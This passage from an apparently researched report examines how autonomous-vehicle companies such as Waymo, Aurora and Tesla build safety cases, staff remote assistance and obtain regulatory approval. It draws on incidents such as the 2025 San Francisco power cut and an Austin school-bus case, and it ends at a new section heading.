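A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in one district with nobody at the wheel. In the argument, the company divides this claim into smaller ones that engineers can test, and explains why the smaller claims together support the large one. Each small claim has to be supported by evidence, such as test results. Aurora writes in a technical paper that evidence without a claim "is simply trivia". A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. Engineers have to look for defeaters and then rebut each one, fix the car or narrow the claim.

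One of the smaller claims might be that the car responds safely to a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. A simplified version of that branch could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down where parked vehicles could hide someone | Speed records from thousands of passes | It slows beside parked cars but not beside a queue outside a school |
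| It detects a person as soon as part of them is visible | Track tests with mannequins; recordings from the road | A running child looks different from a mannequin |
| It brakes or swerves at least as well as an attentive driver | Simulated scenarios | The simulated brakes work better than real ones on a wet road |
| It can still stop if a part fails | Analysis and tests of failures | One electrical fault disables both the main and the backup system |

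The first claim needs its own evidence, because quick braking can't always make up for a poor choice of speed. A car travelling at 25 mph that reacts in half a second and then brakes hard (at 0.7 g) needs about 48 feet to stop. If a person appears 40 feet ahead, the car hits them at about 13 mph. From 20 mph, it would stop in 34 feet. An attentive human driver with the same reaction time would also hit the person from 25 mph, so a test that starts both at that speed would score them as equal. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, mentions limiting a car's speed near hidden areas as one way to reduce this kind of hazard.

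### The UL 4600 standard

UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases of this kind. It dates from April 2020, and a third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers the quality of the safety argument. Its 281 pages contain no driving test and don't prescribe any technology. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020).

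The public therefore learns less from a company's meeting the standard than from a safety label on a kettle. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The developer's own experts make the detailed technical judgement. The assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not include the contents of the case, which the company can keep secret.

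The diagrams that engineers use for safety cases have a similar weakness. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the most common notation shows how an argument is organised but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. A diagram of the parked-vehicle branch could look equally tidy whether it rested on 20 track tests or 20,000. Still, a company that writes its argument down has to state its assumptions, and critics then have something specific to challenge.

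### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its decisions than most of its competitors have, but it has published much less about the results behind them. Its process begins with hazards, which Favarò and colleagues sort into three kinds: those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors; those in how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those in running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Engineers estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it could plausibly do, then reduce any risk that exceeds a target.

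Companies also test how the car responds when someone else creates a dangerous situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo draws these scenarios from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving and its own road tests. Staff act out many of them on a closed track, using mannequins where a real pedestrian would be at risk. Waymo then runs each new version of the software on the recorded sensor data, sometimes changing the speeds or positions of other vehicles to make a crash more likely. It generates some scenarios entirely by computer because they are too fast to stage or need something the track doesn't have, such as a tram.

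Waymo compares the results with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Researchers fitted the model's response time to data from people with their eyes on the road. No real driver is attentive all the time, so the model is a tougher standard than the average human. The model's response is also whichever of braking, swerving left or swerving right works best, while a person has to choose one. The software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries.

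That requirement applies to groups of similar scenarios, so the car may do worse than the model in some scenarios if it does better in others in the group. Waymo gives the model a shorter response time when a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. It also counts a collision with a child as a serious-injury event once the estimated risk of serious injury reaches 1.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian.

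Scanlon (2026) compares Waymo's software with a model driver in 16 simulated conflicts. The software prevented a collision in 12 and the model driver in 10. That difference could easily be luck, but the risk of serious injury was also lower with the software in every case.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a new model, the Reference Driver. It comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), and four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. The company therefore helps to build both the car and the standard it has to meet. This matters because changing one number in the earlier model's response-time formula makes the test harder or easier, as Kusano and colleagues explain.

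Collision avoidance is only one of the 12 criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Others include predicted crash rates, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic law, and how often cars stop in bad places or get stranded. The paper gives no numerical targets, but its authors think industry and regulators should eventually agree on some. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although a single event has blocked a release before.

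Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets in advance and makes the final decision on the release. The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends whether to approve the release. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage, fewer miles in an unfamiliar city or a gradual rollout. After the launch, staff check whether the cars are performing as predicted and can suspend all or part of the service.

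Freeways have been a hard test of this process. When Waymo opened freeway rides in November 2025, one of its engineering directors had already told reporters that construction and police activity could differ there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The following spring, several of its cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones. Waymo paused the service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Its cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

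On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo had suspended part of the service in May, as its process calls for. Its decision to return looks like a mistake, because within about four months its cars had repeated the error that led to the recall. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo is now testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel again.

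### Aurora's safety case for trucks

Aurora built its process around a long list of claims and published the top four levels of that list in August 2021 as its Safety Case Framework. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* divides the framework into five principles, such as "Proficient" and "Fail-Safe", and then into hundreds of claims. Aurora adapts these to each use, vehicle and set of roads, so its freight route from Dallas to Houston needs a different safety case from passenger rides in a city. It likewise decided to validate night driving and each new route separately.

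The framework also covers test trucks with an operator aboard. Having an operator can make it much easier to support a claim about avoiding debris. A company that removes the operator needs other evidence for that claim.

Waymo's 12 criteria also form the main branches of its safety case, so its method is closer to Aurora's than it looks. Waymo has published more detail on how it tests its software and who approves a release, while Aurora has published more of its safety claims. Neither has published enough evidence for an outsider to repeat the judgement. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* says that some of its evidence may be informal internal audits. Aurora published a safety report in March 2025, a month before its first driverless haul. Government Technology quoted Amy Witherite, a Texas lawyer, who was concerned that the report lacked specific detail.

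Aurora says it has closed safety cases for several releases, meaning it judged its trucks acceptably safe without a person at the wheel. PACCAR, which made the first trucks, still wanted an observer in the driver's seat of those.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to estimate what a car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo used it for 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. Engineers gave the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment before the takeover, and let it drive on for a few simulated seconds. They then checked whether the car's new path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would have reacted, and ran the simulation again.

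More than 99.9 per cent of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29. Another 18 contacts really happened, 17 in supervised driving and one in driverless operation. If the simulations were right, the safety drivers had prevented 29 of 46 contacts, or 63 per cent, and counting only the 17 real ones would have made the software look 2.7 times better than it was. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those in which an airbag would probably have gone off, happened only in simulation.

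Replays can overstate or understate the danger. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps up the speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. A simple replay with the software still in control would show the car behind running into the slowing car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

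Replacing the recording with a model driver can create the opposite error if the model is too careful. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot simulation in which a standard model of a following driver produced no collisions because it kept such large gaps. The researchers had to include more aggressive drivers to get realistic results.

Engineers can't check any single answer about what would have happened if the car had acted differently, because they only see what did happen. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets around this by using a simulated town, where researchers can rerun the same event and change only the car's action. This shows whether a method works in that town, but real people are less predictable than simulated ones.

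Newer simulators use neural networks to predict how a scene will continue. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests one trained on videos of accidents. Half a second before a real crash, it predicted a collision in 86 per cent of its attempts, but it also predicted one in 8 per cent of attempts on clips with no crash. If it performed equally well on 10,000 takeovers, 10 of which would have ended in contact, it would flag about 9 of those and about 800 harmless ones, and engineers would still have to tell them apart.

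Counterfactual simulation also starts from takeovers, so it leaves out errors that the safety driver missed. A simulation that checks only for collisions would not flag a car that drove through an empty construction zone without hitting anything.

### Two strategies for removing the driver

Waymo fitted its cars with several kinds of sensor and removed the safety driver in a small area before expanding. Its fifth-generation system has five lidars (sensors that measure distance with lasers), six radars and 29 cameras, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). Tesla sold driver assistance to customers almost everywhere and planned to remove the human supervisor once those customers' driving had produced enough data. Musk considers lidar an unnecessary expense and says that disagreement between different sensors makes a car less safe.

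A small area makes the safety case easier to write, because the car has fewer situations to handle. Extra sensors help most if they fail at different times. If the cameras and the lidars each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 independently, together they would miss only one in 100 million. But if the lidars missed 1 per cent of the pedestrians that the cameras missed, perhaps because of heavy rain, together they would miss one in a million. Removing the driver early also produces direct evidence about driverless operation, and doesn't rely on customers to watch software that rarely fails. The drawbacks are expensive cars and a new round of testing whenever the service expands.

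The case for wide use is that millions of customers meet rare situations sooner and in more places than a test fleet can. Cheaper cars could also spread any safety benefit much faster. However, the company still has to work out how many crashes its customers prevented by taking over. Counterfactual simulation can help, but however much data the company collects, customers will still take over for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to change lanes, and miss some of the errors that matter.

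The strongest evidence for the wide strategy would be if Tesla removed its monitors in a city after very little local testing and then had a crash rate as low as Waymo's on similar streets. If camera-only cars also did as well as Waymo's at night and in bad weather, the cost of lidar would be hard to justify. The narrow strategy would gain support if camera-only cars kept hitting things that lidar would have detected, or if driving in each new city revealed serious faults that years of customer driving had not.

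The evidence so far favours the narrow strategy for removing the driver. Waymo has driven far more miles without a driver than Tesla has. Tesla also removed its monitors one city at a time, so even with its customers' data it needed a small area for the last step. The wide strategy won't necessarily remain slower, because data from Tesla's customers may already have trained its software in much of what it needs for other cities.

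Waymo's trouble on freeways doesn't settle the argument about sensors. In August 2025 Musk said that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because their sensors conflicted, but three months later they were carrying the public there. The failures that California cited a year later involved closed roads and a police manoeuvre, and a car can fail to treat a road as closed even when its sensors detect every cone.

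### Can a company judge its own readiness?

Waymo chooses its targets, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. As internal checks, it separates the team that writes its safety case from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias. But all of them work for Waymo, which earns more when it expands.

Companies also have a strong reason to be careful. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs a Stanford laboratory on intelligent systems, told IBTimes UK that an early freeway accident "could really delay the deployment of these systems". Fear of such a delay probably does most to prevent serious crashes. It gives companies less reason to worry about a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone.

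Outside audits help, but the ones Waymo has announced are limited in scope. In 2025 TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies and interviewed its staff to review how the company manages its safety case. Waymo (2025) says the audit confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance and an international standard. This kind of audit can show that Waymo follows a sensible procedure, but it doesn't determine whether the cars are safe enough. Companies also help write the industry guidance, and Aurora describes its contribution in *Guiding the Industry*.

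An earlier TÜV SÜD review, which examined Waymo's work with emergency services in 2024, did include some driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD confirmed in closed-course tests that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Two years later, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling highway patrol line on a freeway. The test result may have been correct for the situations TÜV SÜD tried, but it was poor evidence of how the cars would handle that one.

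A stronger audit would examine the evidence itself. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, says it pays a third party to do this for each claim in its safety case. But the assessor still works for the company, and the public has to trust a judgement it can't see.

Companies could also publish their predictions before each release, so anyone could compare them with what happened. Waymo already approves its targets in advance. If it had announced in July 2026 how often it expected its cars to enter closed freeway construction zones, the public would now know whether the November incidents were a surprise to Waymo or a risk it had accepted.

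## What do remote helpers do, and how many are needed?

A company that removes safety drivers from its cars still pays people in an office to respond to the cars' requests for help. On most days Waymo seems to have enough of these remote assistants. It had far too few on the evening of 20 December 2025, when traffic lights went dark across much of San Francisco.

### One request, from question to answer

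Suppose a Waymo car approaches roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones, and the software can't determine with confidence whether they close the left lane or the right. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar example, and the steps in this one come mostly from the company's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026.

The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, and Waymo's system passes it to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving, or stops if that is safer. Waymo says the car usually works out the answer before anyone replies.

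If the question is still open, the assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can rewind the video, which helps if a lorry has just blocked the view. The assistant might reply that the left lane is closed, or that the car should use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the assistant proposes a path. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

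The software then checks the reply against what its sensors detect. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the arrangement, says that if an assistant reports an open lane, the software checks whether its sensors have a clear view of that lane and whether anything is in it. It can accept the advice, ask for clarification, or reject it and keep the car where it is. The assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, perhaps from another city. If the car still can't continue, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

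Some requests are not about driving, such as those for an assistant to check whether a passenger has left or the seats are clean. After a collision, an alert should reach the staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms it.

This arrangement avoids the boredom that makes safety drivers miss errors, but assistants see only the situations the car flags. They also start without knowing what happened in the previous minute, like a Level 3 driver who looks up from a book, although the rewind button helps and the situation is usually not urgent.

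### Tesla's last resort and Aurora's locked controls

Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests, and its software decides which car each operator connects to. If advice, a short nudge or a reboot doesn't work, they may drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph. The software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting a command.

At 10 mph, a car travels about 15 feet per second. Tesla hasn't published its transmission delay, but if it were 250 milliseconds, the car would travel less than 4 feet before the operator saw what had happened, and about the same distance again before a command to brake arrived. That is tolerable on an empty road but much less so when a pedestrian is directly in front of the car.

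Aurora's trucks, by contrast, accept no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor a hacker can drive one remotely, Interiano writes. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should still be able to do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway.

Both choices make some sense for the vehicles involved. A truck on a freeway usually has a shoulder to stop on, and a hacker who could steer one would be very dangerous. A robotaxi that stops in a city lane blocks everyone behind it. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. An operator with Tesla's controls might have moved it sooner, if one was free and understood the situation.

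### What seven companies would not tell a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, summarises their replies from February and March 2026. Its main finding is that none of the seven would disclose how often remote helpers assist its cars. The companies were more open about where the helpers work, and most gave some figure for the delay in remote assistance.

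| Company | Where its assistants work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, though it has an unused 2 mph tool |
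| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Of the seven, only Waymo has assistants abroad, and only Waymo has many assistants without an American driving licence. Motional exempts a few employees from its licence requirement because they can't get one due to a physical disability.

Markey's office treats delay as a serious danger and cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. It concedes that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself. Having the assistant in the Philippines would add only about 1 per cent to a 20-second exchange. The time the assistant spends looking and deciding matters far more, because a school bus can extend its stop arm during those seconds. The concern about licences is more reasonable, since an assistant who has never driven in Texas knows its road rules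 only from training.

The companies gave several reasons for keeping the number of requests secret. Waymo called the number a trade secret that would show rivals how its engineering is progressing, and said it means little anyway because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility said the figures would mislead because companies have no standard way of counting requests. Nuro mentioned security and privacy.

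May Mobility has a point that request totals can be misleading. A check for a dirty seat and a path around a fire engine might each count as one request. A company could also cut its total by making its cars request help less often, which would probably make them less safe. Both problems are reasons to publish more detail. Markey also asked how often human input changes a car's plan, and that figure would be harder to misread. The trade-secret argument is weaker, at least for Waymo, which revealed a fair amount on the same day by publishing its staffing, fleet size and weekly mileage.

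### Forty-three cars each

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. HumanProgress quotes the newsletter Understanding AI, which described 70 as "surprisingly small", with big implications for whether Waymo can make money.

Waymo has 70 remote helpers on duty at any time, though some reports took this to be the total number it employs. Covering those 70 positions for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 hours of work, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

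Cruise gave comparable figures in November 2023, shortly after its cars stopped driving. It said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that a car began a remote session every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, said cars spent 2 to 4 per cent of their time getting help. At those rates, one assistant working without pause could have served 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise kept a good deal of spare capacity. A Waymo assistant covers two to three times as many cars as a Cruise assistant did, though Cruise may have counted only cars in service.

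Less is known about Chinese fleets. Pony.ai, one of the larger operators, said in 2025 that it was aiming for one assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Chinese guidance from 2023 calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, so the ratios there may reflect the rules more than how much help the cars need. Waymo's letter implies that some Chinese companies use remote driving, which requires one person per car for as long as it lasts.

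Waymo's figure of 43 cars per assistant includes parked cars. Its fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a car in service averages 15 mph, including stops, about 1,590 cars are driving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. The true number is somewhat higher, because the 70 assistants include the senior team that deals with collisions and the police, who may have little time for routine questions, such as those about traffic cones.

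### The people outside the ratio

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce behind a driverless fleet. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a worker at one of Waymo's depots in the San Francisco area. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* retells the interview and reports that each depot has about 70 staff. Handlers park and charge the cars, collect their data and deal with technical faults, while others clean up after passengers.

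If each of Waymo's 14 cities had just one such depot, about 980 depot workers would serve 3,800 cars, or roughly one worker for every four cars. This estimate is crude, since the Bay Area alone has several depots and smaller cities may need fewer people, but it suggests that cleaning and charging the cars takes more people than assisting them remotely.

The costs differ in the same way. Waymo doesn't publish what it pays its assistants, but if each hour cost $30, the 11,760 hours would cost about $353,000 a week. That is 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The depot worker earned $29 an hour, and paying 980 people that wage for a 40-hour week would cost about $1.1 million, three times as much. Putting a driver in each of the 1,590 moving cars, at $30 an hour, would cost about $8 million a week, or $20 a ride. Under these assumptions, using remote assistants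 instead of drivers cuts that labour cost by about 95 per cent, though the cars still need depot workers.

Waymo doesn't employ all these people directly. The depot worker was a contractor for Transdev, a transport company, and got a week of training. Handlers learned which depot they would work at only two hours before a shift. Waymo supervises its assistants in the Philippines partly through vendors, according to its letter. Aurora's assistants are employees who can receive shares in the company, but they work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes.

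Those schedules could affect safety. A steady flow of questions helps keep an assistant alert, but one who supports a small fleet may wait a long time between requests and then have to concentrate at once. That problem seems more likely on Aurora's night shift. Aurora trains its assistants to manage fatigue and lets them report it without penalty, but there is little independent research on how well people do this job. The depot account comes from a single worker, so it can't show conditions across the company.

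### How many questions can 70 people answer?

If an answer takes 20 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, each assistant would answer 90 requests an hour, and 70 assistants would answer 6,300. Waymo's cars drive about 23,800 miles in that hour, so the assistants could handle one request for every 3.8 miles.

That rate is a maximum based on assumed inputs, not an estimate of how often Waymo's cars ask for help. The assistants could handle only one request every 7.6 miles if answers took 40 seconds, or in a busy hour with twice the usual mileage. The calculation counts only requests that a person answers, so the cars could send many more if they resolved most of them before a person answered. Still, it shows that 70 people could just about support a fleet that needed answers as often as Cruise's cars started sessions in 2023.

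The spare half of their time matters because requests come at random. With 35 assistants busy on average, that number would typically vary by about 6 in either direction, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once. If they were busy 95 per cent of the time, the average would be 66 or 67, an ordinary fluctuation would occupy all 70, and cars would often have to wait.

This reasoning fails when the cars all run into the same problem at once. If 500 cars ask for help within one minute, the 70 assistants can answer only 210 of them in that time, even if they drop everything else, leaving 290 waiting. If no other cars ask, the assistants clear the queue in less than another minute and a half. But if another 300 cars ask during the second minute, 380 will be waiting at the end of it, and the queue will grow by 90 cars a minute for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

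### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, after a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

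This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. Cars waited at junctions that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Its account doesn't say how many cars got stuck. According to a filing by Waymo (2026), a judge at the state's utilities commission asked in January for the number and length of the stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the company's reluctance to answer. The Voice of San Francisco later reported 1,593 stoppages and a little over 800 cars that entered the affected area. Several accounts mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stoppages with cars. On average, each car that entered the area stopped about twice.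 The cars stopped roughly once for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that these stoppages lasted two minutes or more, and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency-services hotline. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews and that one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo counted 62 cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that first responders moved, but the city's emergency director told a hearing in March that her colleagues had moved many cars.

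Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right. Having one car wait for confirmation at a dark junction is a precaution, but having hundreds wait can stop traffic. Waymo designed the check when its fleet was small and didn't revise it in time.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. An assistant who takes requests in the order they arrive could give a car the right answer while another car still blocks its way. Waymo told the hearing that it now sorts problems by priority.

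A company can prepare for the next power cut by having its cars request help less often, by having more people ready to respond, or by taking cars off the road sooner. Waymo has taken the first approach, with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes a human check, but the cars crossed thousands of dark signals that day without a reported crash, so the check probably added little at most of them. Waymo also says it can bring in more assistants during an emergency, though it wouldn't tell the supervisors how many.

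Zoox described the third method in its letter to Markey. Zoox tracks its assistants' workload and can reduce the number of robotaxis available when that workload gets too high. Waymo kept its service running on 20 December partly so that passengers could finish their trips, and partly because the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity were too optimistic. A fixed rule, such as taking no new passengers once the average wait for an answer passes one minute, would have made the decision depend less on those forecasts.

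### The school bus and the wrong answer

Three weeks later, a single assistant handling a single question made a different kind of mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB, the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

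Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary.

The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant made the error. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, looked at the wrong vehicle or misread the question. The other drivers who went past may also have made it look as though the bus wasn't loading. Markey's office suggests that a foreign licence or a slow connection might explain the error. However, the assistant was in Michigan, according to the NTSB page the office cites, so overseas staffing wasn't the cause, and a delay of about 150 milliseconds is unlikely to have mattered. The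 assistant didn't need much knowledge of Texas law either, because the question was about what was in the picture.

The wording of the question may not have helped. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. An assistant who doesn't know that the car is about to drive past children might take less care than one who has to answer "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?"

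The companies say their cars can refuse bad advice. This works when the car has its own evidence that the advice is wrong, such as a cyclist on the path an assistant suggested. In Austin, the car asked because its software couldn't answer the question, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer. The ability to refuse therefore offers much less protection when an assistant is wrong about what the sensors have detected.

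A calculation with invented numbers shows how a reasonable system could still make this mistake. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 60 per cent, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

A 3 per cent chance of error might be acceptable for a question about cones, but it is far too high for a bus with children around it, especially as little is lost by waiting. If the car needed a second "No" from another assistant who judged independently, the chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor video could make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the bus drove off.

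Waymo says it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may make the assistant more careful, but it doesn't change how much the car relies on a single answer.

### Will the cars stop asking?

Waymo says in its letter that its cars' requests for help per mile have fallen "materially" and that it expects the rate to keep improving. Motional turns some of the paths its staff have reviewed into training data so that its cars won't have to request the same help again. Shi and colleagues cite researchers who see remote operation as a "bridging technology", useful until cars can handle more situations themselves.

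Koopman thinks this misses the point. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he assumes robotaxis will have remote helpers and asks whether the car and the helper together are safe enough. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Such regulation would make little sense if remote assistance were about to disappear.

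Waymo is probably right about requests per mile, though outsiders can't check. To cover ten times the distance with the same 70 people, it would have to receive 90 per cent fewer requests per mile that need an answer, or answer them much faster. Motional's experience with unusual obstacles suggests that one particular kind of request can be greatly reduced.

Koopman and Cummings are probably right that people will keep a safety role. The number of assistants a company needs depends on its busiest hour as well as its average one, and a power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once, even if they rarely need help on an ordinary day. Someone also has to talk to the police after a crash. Removing the last assistants would save little money, because at the assumed wage they already cost less than a dollar a ride, and a company can lose its permission to operate over one badly handled emergency.

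The job may get harder as the numbers fall. If cars learn to deal with cones and double-parked vans by themselves, the questions that still reach assistants will be about flooded streets, confused police scenes and school buses with unclear signals. Assistants will then have fewer easy cases to practise on, a problem Bainbridge described among plant operators in 1983. Waymo already trains its assistants on recordings of real events. It will probably have to rely on these recordings more, because assistants might otherwise go months without seeing the situations where a wrong answer does the most harm.

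## How do regulators decide when the person may leave?

A company that thinks its cars no longer need a safety driver may still need a regulator's approval. California requires one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer a commercial service. For years, Texas let companies remove the driver when they judged themselves ready. The federal government mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Whether or not they require approval in advance, regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them.

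### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had rules for testing with a driver since 2014 and for driverless testing and deployment since April 2018. Few companies have reached driverless deployment. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver. Only six had ever received a permit to test without one, and only three had received a permit for driverless deployment.

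Each permit covers a particular operational design domain, so a company has to apply again when it wants to expand. On 21 November 2025 the DMV enlarged Waymo's area, which had previously covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and little more than the city of Los Angeles. Waymo then had to ask a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which Waymo did in its *Advice Letter 0004*. Its planned service in San Diego depended on the commission's approval, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

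On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that set a minimum test mileage for the first time. Companies must test cars for 50,000 miles at each stage and heavy trucks, which California had previously banned from driving themselves, for 500,000 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 miles of each stage in other states.

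The 50,000-mile requirement for cars is too low to prove much. If nobody got hurt in that distance, the basic formula would show only that the car had fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles, a limit about 30 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's fleet now drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. The minimum can keep out a company that has hardly tested, but the DMV must otherwise rely on other evidence, chiefly the company's safety case.

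The DMV may see only a summary of that case. Companies must describe how their evidence supports it, but they don't have to submit all the evidence, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says could be "highly technical and voluminous". The department can ask for more information about particular incidents. This seems a sensible way to use a small staff, but it lets the company choose what the DMV sees first.

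The new rules also end California's disengagement reports, which the DMV decided "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report system failures, total mileage and immobilisations, even after they have a deployment permit. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. The mileage reports are an improvement because outsiders need them to calculate crash rates.

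The reports on immobilisation will miss most of the occasions when cars get stuck. A stop counts only if it is in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives off doesn't count. By Waymo's count, someone retrieved or moved the car in only about 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, so about 96 per cent would not have met the definition.

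California now requires remote assistants to have training and a driving licence. The licence can be foreign, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can continue working. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

### Texas and the federal recall system

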